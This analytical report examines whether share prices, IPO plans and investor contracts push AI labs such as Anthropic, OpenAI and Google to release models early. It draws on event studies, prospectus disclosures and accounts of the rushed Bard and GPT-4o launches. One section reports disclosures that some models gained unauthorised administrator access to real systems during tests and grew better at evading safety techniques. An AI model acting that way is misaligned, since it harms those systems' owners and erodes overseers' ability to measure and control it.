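DeepSeek's launch hurt the share prices of rival AI developers and their suppliers. Zhao measured abnormal returns from January 21 to January 28, 2025, adjusting for market movements, company size and valuation. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. In a separate analysis, American companies that had discussed generative AI on their earnings calls in the previous two years gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, which Zhao valued at about $200 billion across 733 companies. The paper is preliminary and covers a single launch.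 The period also included the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, but that should have helped suppliers and reduced the measured loss.

DeepSeek has no listed shares, so nobody can say how the launch affected its value. But Zhao's result shows how a rival's launch could lead investors to put pressure on a company. Shareholders who have just lost 4.6% will want to know how the company plans to respond, and a new model is the natural answer.

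Suppliers may gain when the launching lab looks likely to buy more hardware. Taiwan makes many of the chips and servers that labs use. Chou, Chen and He found in *OpenAI's technological announcements* that Taiwanese shares associated with AI beat those of matched companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened over longer windows. This could mean that investors needed time to absorb the news, but it could also mean that AI shares were rising steadily and a longer window caught more of the rise.

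### The bond market

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for economy-wide effects of AI launches. They studied US government bond yields, the annual return an investor gets by buying a bond at its current price. Their sample covered 30 launch dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around launches after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

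Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a different pattern in a larger sample of 47 launches, measuring yields over the 15 trading days before and after each launch. Of the 47 models, 24 were closed, so users could reach them only through the developer or its partners, and 23 were open-weight, so anyone could download them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed launches and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The effect across all 47 was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between launches that brought the Metaculus forecasts forward and launches that pushed them back, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's result.

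Björkegren raised another puzzle about the earlier estimates. Added together, they imply that the launches of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large effect for a few product announcements when the average yield was about 4.25%. Björkegren also saw signs that AI-related technology shares did worse around open launches, which would fit Zhao's finding about DeepSeek, but the data were too noisy for a confident conclusion.

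A lab has no obvious reason to care how its launch affects government bonds. These studies matter here mainly for their assumption that labs don't choose launch dates according to anything else that moves the market. Without it, researchers couldn't treat a launch as the cause of a price change. One of Andrews and Farboodi's tests treats launch dates as random within each calendar year.

The studies by Andrews and Farboodi and by Borri and colleagues assume that investors don't influence launch dates, so they can't be used to rule out that influence. If a lab waited until investors were optimistic, rising AI shares would help bring about the launch, and a researcher could easily mistake the rise for an effect of the launch. Yields in the first study and shares in the second did begin to move before the launch dates, but this could also be because outside testers often see a model early and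 news leaks.

### The launching company's own shares

Alphabet has the longest useful share-price record of any frontier developer's parent. On July 16, 2026, its shares closed down 4.4%, at $354.64, after reports that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model would be several months late, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so its market value fell by nearly $200 billion that day. Five days later, The News International's *Gemini AI model delays put Alphabet under pressure ahead of Q2 earnings* (2026) reported that the delay had added to investors' doubts about Alphabet's spending on data centres.

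Google presented Gemini 4 Argon, a big model, on September 30, but the launch did not lift Alphabet's share price, according to the German market report *Aktie konsolidiert* (2026). Moadel (2026) reported in *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* that the shares slipped on October 1 while the technology sector rose.

The example of the 90% expected model would predict a large fall in the share price after a delay and no change after a launch. If that explains what happened to Alphabet's shares, the pressure on the company is real, but it comes from fear of disappointing investors rather than hope of a reward. A manager who remembers the company losing $200 billion in market value in an afternoon would have good reason to avoid announcing another delay.

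The July fall in Alphabet's shares is weak evidence that investors punish lateness itself. StockStory's explanation was published the same day, covers a single price move, and doesn't adjust for movement in the wider market. According to the reports, the model had also fallen short of Google's own expectations in programming. Investors may have sold because the model was weak, in which case launching it on time would not have prevented the fall. Alphabet's shares had already fallen in 2023 after a public demonstration of its Bard chatbot included an error, so a flawed launch can also hurt the share price.

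*Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an informal analysis by Synopticon Research, gives a more positive figure. It covers 392 occasions when a model set a record on a standard test, and reports an average abnormal return of 2.4% on Google's shares around 64 of the company's own records, with a t-statistic of 3.47. But one model can set several records on the same day, so the same price movement can be counted more than once. This almost certainly happened with Microsoft, whose four records have an infinite t-statistic, which requires all four returns to be identical. If it also happened with Google, the result is much less certain than it looks. The analysis also lists an average loss of 1.3% for OpenAI, which has no listed shares, so that figure must come from another company's share price.

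The evidence on Meta is even more limited. Terada measured Meta's shares around OpenAI's announcements, and Borri and colleagues used Meta's launches as event dates but did not report a separate result for its shares. Neither study covers Meta's most recent models. Like Alphabet, Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so its share price is a weak test.

Zhipu and MiniMax would make better test cases. Both are Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and AI models are most of their business. Borri and colleagues' study includes 36 launches by smaller developers, among them Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5, both from February 2026. But the researchers measured American shares, so the study doesn't show how either company's own investors responded.

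Anthropic is now the purest example of a publicly traded AI lab among the leading American labs, but as of December 4 its shares had traded for only 11 days. The evidence consists of press reports, and the share price has swung sharply.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $83 IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Week of November 23, lowest | $73.85 | −11% |
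| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 4, highest | $124.17 | +50% |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their IPO price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They lost much of that gain within about half an hour, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) noted that American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day. The next morning, Anthropic's shares were down another 6% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

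*Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell on November 23 while shares in AI infrastructure companies surged. *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) described the recovery that followed, including a 15.9% rise on November 30, and noted that it coincided with debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. On December 4 the shares reached a new high during trading, then quickly turned down and were at one point 5.5% lower on the day (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*). Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, so funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares whatever the company launches.

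Nobody could pick out the effect of one model among swings this large. Borri and colleagues base their adjustments on prices from 250 to 30 trading days before each launch, and Anthropic won't have that much price history until about November 2027. Even then, a modest gain would be hard to detect. If Anthropic's shares typically moved 6% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 36 launches to detect an average launch-day gain of 2%. At one launch every two months, that would take six years.

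### What listing did to companies in other industries

Going public may also change how a company develops products over several years, regardless of how its share price moves on launch day. Researchers have studied this in industries where many companies have listed.

In *Going Public*, Simone Wies and Christine Moorman (2015) tracked about 40,000 product introductions by American makers of packaged consumer goods between 1980 and 2011. They compared companies that went public with similar companies that stayed private, and corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to list. After listing, companies introduced more new products, and more varieties of each, but they introduced fewer breakthroughs and entered fewer categories that were new to them. Wies and Moorman argued that shareholders' short-term expectations encourage safer products, and that disclosure rules make bold plans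 easier for rivals to copy.

An AI lab that followed this pattern would release frequent small updates and take fewer risks on something really new. But labs already released frequent updates while they were private. The launch calendar that Borri and colleagues compiled includes four numbered OpenAI models in seven months: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 the following March. A similar run from Anthropic in 2027 would therefore not show that its IPO was responsible.

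A company can also launch more products without launching them before they are ready. A small update may need less testing than a new model, and a company that takes fewer risks might become safer. Evidence from packaged goods can't show whether more frequent AI releases are less ready, because packaged goods don't have dangerous abilities that take months to find.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studies American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that went public with those that withdrew and stayed private. Struggling companies are more likely to withdraw, so a direct comparison would be misleading. To isolate the effect of going public, Bernstein used the Nasdaq's return in the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but shouldn't otherwise affect the quality of its research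 years later.

Going public reduced the citations each patent received from later patents by roughly 40% but did not significantly change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

The finding about staff seems the most relevant to AI labs. Once employees can sell their shares, those who are already rich have less reason to stay, and a lab could lose experienced safety testers as easily as researchers. The patent result applies less well, because labs keep much of their best work secret and a less original model could still be ready for its users. Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay somewhat resemble Bernstein's two groups, but one company in each group is too few to separate the effect of listing from the labs' other differences.

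The most direct evidence of managers' motives comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. To make earnings smoother, 78% said they would give up some long-term value, though most of them would give up only a little.

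The executives were describing what they would do rather than what they had done. But people don't usually exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company, so the true figures could well be higher. The executives also had little obvious reason to treat safety testing differently from research or maintenance, because all three cost money now and their benefits are easy to miss in the next quarterly report.

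The survey is less clear about launch dates. A new model is expensive to run, so a finance chief who wanted to protect this quarter's earnings might prefer to launch it later. But if investors care more about revenue growth, as many of Anthropic's seem to, the company has a reason to launch earlier, because a new model can bring in customers sooner.

A revenue target should encourage labs to launch early in a quarter, because a model released in the last of the quarter's 13 weeks adds only one week of sales. A lab that mainly wanted to impress shareholders would instead launch shortly before publishing its results, when it would have something new to talk about but very little extra revenue to report.

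## What Anthropic and OpenAI told investors around their 2026 listing plans

Share prices can show how investors react to a launch, but not what the lab expects to gain or lose from it. A company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose some of those expectations in a Form S-1, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates share sales. Buyers can sue if the prospectus in the form is false or leaves out something important.

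Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, and the company amended it at least three times before selling any shares. OpenAI postponed its IPO, so there is less evidence about its thinking, and it comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and press reports.

Fear of lawsuits makes a prospectus more candid than most company documents, but it also leads lawyers to list nearly everything that could go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A company that warns in its risk section that it might put speed ahead of safety has admitted to a motive, but the warning doesn't show whether it ever acted on that motive.

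### What Anthropic loses by waiting

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It added that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reported. The company also warned in the prospectus that delaying or limiting its models could slow it relative to its rivals.

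Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of that, or more than $13.6 billion.

That 80% share shows that customers switch quickly, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic would have lost by launching later. If every customer moved to the newest model on the day it appeared and spent exactly as much as before, nearly all revenue would come from recent models even though the launches had added nothing to sales.

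The company's growth allows a rough estimate of the revenue a delay would have lost. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 14% a month. If new models caused all of that growth, and a month's delay had pushed it back by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower. The real loss could be smaller, because some customers were buying more of what they already used, or larger if the delay had sent customers to a rival.

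A launch can reduce revenue too. Nolan reported that price cuts introduced with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, but the reduction means that a new model doesn't automatically improve the next set of results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found a longer-term reason for Anthropic to move fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he described the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also concluded that the company would not slow down on its own, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to do so.

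This plan puts more pressure on training than on release, because a lab can use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it. But the lab needs customers' money to fund that research, and they will pay less if the model on sale has fallen behind.

### What it loses by hurrying

Anthropic also told investors that its reputation for safety attracts business customers. A bank or hospital that lets a model work on its systems has good reason to care whether the model stays within its instructions. If such customers choose Anthropic because they trust it, Anthropic could lose more business from a bad launch than a rival would.

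Anthropic has been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon since it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The dispute is unrelated to launch dates, but the warning shows that Anthropic believes it can lose customers' trust quickly.

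A company can lose business by releasing a disappointing model as well as a dangerous one. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to weak products. He wrote that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of the company's main models, and that customers were concerned about how another model, Fable, retains data. He also mentioned the strength of OpenAI's new model and that customers may use less AI in summer. This is one informed observer's opinion, and nobody has separated the causes. If he is right about the products, releasing models frequently did not protect Anthropic from a slowdown.

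Computing costs give Anthropic another reason to delay a release, because a popular launch can increase revenue but reduce profit when capacity is expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. It also pointed to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

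The figures in Anthropic's statements give more weight to speed than to caution. Investors can see what recent models earned, but the accounts don't include the value of a good reputation.

Anthropic's prospectus also told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, Nolan reported. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so Anthropic would bear only part of the harm from the worst outcomes. In the worked example, bearing only part of the harm leads a lab to launch early even without a reward from investors.

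### The new model Anthropic considered in September

The most direct report linking an Anthropic launch to its IPO is *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times on September 19. Three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3. Anthropic declined to comment.

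Astra had made some investors nervous. They told Reuters they were reassessing Anthropic's position as the leading provider of AI to businesses, and possible buyers of its shares were asking whether OpenAI could take customers from it. Axios had warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be brief.

Two sets of spending figures supported these worries. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense-management company Ramp, while Anthropic's Claude Fable accounted for about 8%. On the routing service OpenRouter, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the previous week, for the first time in more than two and a half years.

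Neither figure shows that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in the whole business market. The Ramp comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic sells several. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch models easily, and many would try an impressive new model in its second week. A large company that has spent months building software around Claude can't switch as easily.

Some other investors who already held shares, or who planned to buy into both IPOs, also saw no significant threat from Astra because Anthropic's lead was large and big companies take a long time to change suppliers. Investors also expected the lead to keep passing between labs as each launched new models. Some thought cheap open-weight models were a bigger danger to both companies.

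Anthropic's revenue was higher than OpenAI's, according to the figures available at the time. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's had passed $40 billion that month.

But Anthropic's growth was already slowing. If the July figure was that month's sales multiplied by 12, the company sold about $5.4 billion in July. To reach $17 billion for the quarter, it needed an average of only $5.8 billion in August and September. Its managers would have seen those monthly figures well before investors did, so they had a commercial reason to want a better product even if no investor had complained.

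Anthropic's motive for the possible launch is difficult to identify. The story's sources described the launch as a response to a direct rival. The IPO was approaching and investors were worried about the same rival, but nobody in the story said that Anthropic wanted to launch to get a better price for its shares. Investor pressure is a reasonable inference, but the story is direct evidence only of pressure from a competitor.

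Investors also gave the company a reason to delay launches. Rising interest rates made them care more about how soon it would earn steady profits. People familiar with the company's thinking said it had discussed how to balance spending on new AI models against profitability. In the economic models, impatient investors always bring the launch forward, but real investors who want profits soon may prefer that a lab delay an expensive launch and sell more of its existing products.

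One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision. The story gave no earlier launch date or evidence that the company planned to skip a check. It shows that Anthropic considered a launch for competitive reasons, but not that it moved a launch date.

### What the order of events can show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after the story appeared. The table places the main launches beside the steps towards the IPO.

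| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before first trading |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic files a draft prospectus confidentially | 171 |
| A few weeks before September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | – |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 77 |
| September 12 | Altman rules out an OpenAI IPO in 2026 | 68 |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
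| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | 24 |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds its third-quarter results | 17 |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 10 |
| November 18 | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 | 1 |
| November 19 | Shares begin trading on Nasdaq | 0 |

*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives an approximate date for Fable 5.1, but the date is too vague to tell whether Fable 5.1 came before or after Astra.

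Opus 5.5 looks like the model that Reuters' sources were discussing, though they didn't name it. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it the company's first release since Amodei's appeal for a slower pace and says that outside evaluators, including METR, tested it before release. Opus 5.5 came out only 19 days after Astra. Anthropic had almost certainly done most of the training before Astra's release, so Astra can't explain why the model existed, but it could have affected the launch date, the price or the decision to release this particular version.

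Anthropic's pricing is consistent with an effort to keep its customers. Opus 5.5 cost 20% less per unit of text than Opus 5, and Anthropic said typical work would cost about 40% less because the model also needed less text to finish a task. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company was promoting performance close to its top system at a much lower price. The lower price might have pleased investors who wanted more growth, but it would also have appealed to any customer thinking of moving to Astra.

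The launches had little time to improve the third-quarter results that IPO investors would see. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, and Fable 5.2 came out after the quarter ended. If either launch helped to sell shares, it did so through test scores, publicity and early reactions from users.

Fable 5.2 has the more suspicious date, but Anthropic was launching models so often that the timing could easily be chance. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced faster, cheaper versions of Anthropic's most capable models nine days before the company priced its shares. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. A company that launched a model every 48 days, regardless of its IPO, would have a 50% chance of launching one in the 24 days between publishing its prospectus and its first day of trading.

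The final IPO date can also be misleading, because Anthropic didn't know it in September. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Lauricella described the IPO as likely in late September or October. By September 19, the company was not expected to start marketing its shares before mid-October, and people familiar with the plans said it might wait until after the November midterm elections. Opus 5.5 came out 58 days before trading began, but only about three weeks before marketing could have started under the plan at the time. To Anthropic's managers, the release would therefore have seemed closer to the IPO than the table suggests.

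Anthropic controlled its launch dates and, within limits, its IPO date, so it might instead have waited to sell shares until it had a strong model on the market. The table would look the same, but investors would have delayed the IPO without changing the model's schedule. Only comparing an internal launch plan from before September with the actual dates could show whether the launch or the IPO moved.

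### What a better share price was worth

A company has an unusually strong reason to impress investors just before an IPO, because a higher IPO price means it raises more money from each share it sells. Once the shares are trading, a higher price makes existing shareholders richer but brings the company no money unless it sells more shares.

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83, raising $79.4 billion before costs, while existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Each extra dollar on the share price would have raised about $956 million more for the company. If a successful launch had lifted the price by 5%, Anthropic would have raised roughly $4 billion more, nearly 25% of one quarter's revenue.

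Demand for Anthropic's shares rose at the last moment. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, the company expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at a price above that range, raising $20 billion more than the $61 billion the original offer would have raised at the middle of the range.

No one can say how much of the increase came from Fable 5.2. Investors had known about the model for eight days when Anthropic filed the lower range, so that range should already have reflected it. Some professional investors still had doubts. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald, who called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned uncertainty about the company's lasting advantages over its rivals.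 A strong new model can ease that doubt, but only until a rival launches a better one.

Anthropic also had little immediate need for the money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could have postponed its IPO or accepted a lower price without running out of funds. The founders kept just over half the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not have forced them into a launch.

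### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

On September 12, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, calling the moment ill-advised because of concerns about AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

Evidence from that week suggests that buyers were not too worried about safety to pay a good price, if that is what he meant. According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), investors were largely unmoved when Anthropic insiders warned that AI could destroy humanity, and such talk helped AI companies' prospects in the short term. Anthropic then sold its shares above the expected range after warning in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

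Altman's explanation makes more sense if he meant that OpenAI might soon have to make expensive safety decisions and didn't want to make them under the scrutiny of new public shareholders. He would then be accepting the main worry about IPOs, that shareholders can make it harder to delay or restrict a model. That would be an important admission from the head of a frontier lab, but his brief reported remark is too unclear to count as one.

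Other explanations are less flattering. Anthropic's run rate was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's, and two IPOs in the same season would have made it easy for investors to compare the companies in detail. Rising interest rates made investors more demanding about profits. OpenAI could also still raise money privately, and was trying to do so that month. It later struggled to raise the full amount at the valuation it wanted, which suggests that a public sale might have gone badly too, although those problems became visible only after Altman's announcement.

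The decision also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hurried Astra for an IPO. The company launched Astra nine days before Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, and he had probably started considering the question before the launch. A private funding round was a more immediate reason to impress investors.

OpenAI also held back some of Astra's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported on September 2 that the model had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first. Axios described both labs as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A staged release can serve both purposes by showing investors a powerful model while assuring governments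 that access to it is limited.

Postponing an IPO removes one deadline, but the lab still needs investors. If the deadline was an important source of pressure, OpenAI should launch models less hurriedly in the months after September 12 than in the run-up to any later IPO. That comparison will be better evidence than the date of a single launch, provided that rivals' launches and the supply of chips don't change too much between the two periods.

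### Money with conditions attached

Pressure from investors is easiest to prove when they put it in a contract, as some of OpenAI's investors have. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a commitment of up to $40 billion that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October.

Amazon's February 2026 agreement with OpenAI bears more directly on launch dates. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that these could include going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

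An IPO condition would put pressure on the listing date, and only indirectly on model releases. It would also make OpenAI's postponement more costly. That gives Altman's stated reason some support, since companies don't usually delay receiving $35 billion without a serious reason. A technical condition could encourage a lab to announce a breakthrough early, but the lab might be able to satisfy the investor with an unreleased model. Neither condition would pay a lab for launching a product by a certain day.

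Anthropic had also borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. According to Nolan, this explains most of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. The charge used no cash. A faster launch would not have reduced it, and would have increased the reported loss if it had raised the company's value.

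Contracts with suppliers probably put more pressure on Anthropic than these notes did. The company had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing capacity and infrastructure. That total is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mills reported that some agreements require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements and force it to repay debts early.

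So even if its shareholders were patient, Anthropic would need its revenue to keep growing. If it lost customers to a rival because a model was late, it would be left paying for unused chips.

### What a company may say before it sells shares

American law limits how a company can promote itself before an IPO. The company may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, and the SEC can treat general publicity as an illegal offer if it seems designed to create demand for the shares. In 2004 the software company Salesforce had to delay its IPO after its chief executive let a *New York Times* reporter follow him around while the company was preparing to go public.

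Under Rule 135, a company can announce a planned IPO but can include only a few basic facts. Anthropic used this rule for its June notice, in which it said that the number and price of the shares were not yet set and that the offering would depend on market conditions.

The rules still let a company launch products. Rule 169 protects the ordinary factual information that a private company regularly gives its customers, including advertisements and product news, but not forecasts. Announcing that a model is available today, with its price and test results, is therefore safer than promising a much better one in the spring.

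An IPO may give a lab a reason to launch a model sooner instead of only describing it. A private lab can show an unfinished model to a few large investors who have agreed to keep it secret. It can't do that with everyone who might buy shares in an IPO, and public hints about future models carry legal risk, so the simplest way to show them a new model is to launch it. This reasoning is plausible, but none of the evidence shows that Anthropic followed it.

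After the listing, Regulation FD similarly bars a company from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. If a big shareholder asks whether Anthropic has an answer to a rival's new model, the company can't offer reassurance by sharing details of an important unannounced product unless it also tells the whole market.

### Whether public disclosure makes labs safer

Going public could also make a lab more careful. A listed company has to disclose its main risks, and its directors can be sued if they mislead investors. Journalists, customers and governments can read these disclosures too, so a lab that expects to disclose its failures has more reason to prevent them.

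Anthropic's prospectus includes details that support this argument. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reported, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to avoid oversight.

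Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

A prospectus is meant to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that Anthropic's prospectus left out most of the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. A fault that could injure outsiders without costing the company much may matter very little to a shareholder, even if it matters a great deal to the public.

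Readers also disagreed about how candid Anthropic had been. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, who compared them with what the company says elsewhere, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look as much like a normal company as possible. Both can be right, because a warning that sounds extreme to a financial journalist may be mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

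Risk disclosures can influence a company through its investors only if they act on what they read, and Anthropic's sold-out IPO suggests that the warnings didn't deter many of them. Disclosure may work better through customers and governments, who have more to lose from an unsafe model, but timing limits its value to them too. Anthropic published its prospectus two weeks before it released Fable 5.2, and a prospectus covers the business as a whole. A customer who wanted to know whether that model had passed its tests would have needed the system card.

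## Launches that were brought forward

Filings and funding deals can show why a lab might want to launch early, but confirming that it did requires knowing the earlier plan, and nearly everyone who knows that plan works at the lab. Journalists have described four launches in useful detail: Google's Bard in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Most of their sources were anonymous. In a 2026 trial, named witnesses testified under oath about how OpenAI approved some of its older releases.

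### Google's Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red", an internal emergency in which a company moves staff from other projects to one urgent problem. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Only a small group of testers could use Bard at first.

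In Google's advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board, according to CNBC.

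Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21. A month later, Bloomberg published a report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. One employee had written in February that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Members of the AI governance team had also judged that it wasn't ready, but the team's leader, Jen Gennai, had overruled them. Gennai responded that the decision wasn't hers alone and that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

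This is good evidence that some of Google's staff thought the launch was too early. The evidence that the date moved is much weaker, because nobody has published an earlier plan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). He could have meant a few months after ChatGPT, in which case Bard arrived more or less on time, or a few months after Bard's actual launch, in which case Google hurried.

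Alphabet's shares fell after a visible mistake, so the fall can't show that investors wanted Bard sooner. If any managers had hoped to reassure investors with a quick announcement, it had the opposite effect. Google's AI products were still making mistakes a year or more after Bard's announcement, so haste was probably only part of what was wrong with Bard. In 2024, as Goldman recalled, the company apologised for inaccurate historical images from its Gemini model, and its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks.

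### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date before the safety team finished testing the model for catastrophic risks, and that the team then rushed through the tests in a week. Its sources were three people familiar with the events, one of whom complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

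A member of the testing team and OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that the schedule was tight but disagreed about whether it did any damage. The tester told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but not in the best way. The spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days for their work and no time to double-check it. Analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated the model just inside the "medium" level for persuasion, at which the company's rules still allowed a release. If this was the same finding, the hurry led to a wrong test result, but a correct one would not have stopped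 the launch.

The Post's sources said that the launch date was fixed and that a test was squeezed in before it. The claim that OpenAI had moved the date comes from a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April. They allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, that Sam Altman chose May 13 after learning of Google's event, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Other families filed similar suits in November 2025.

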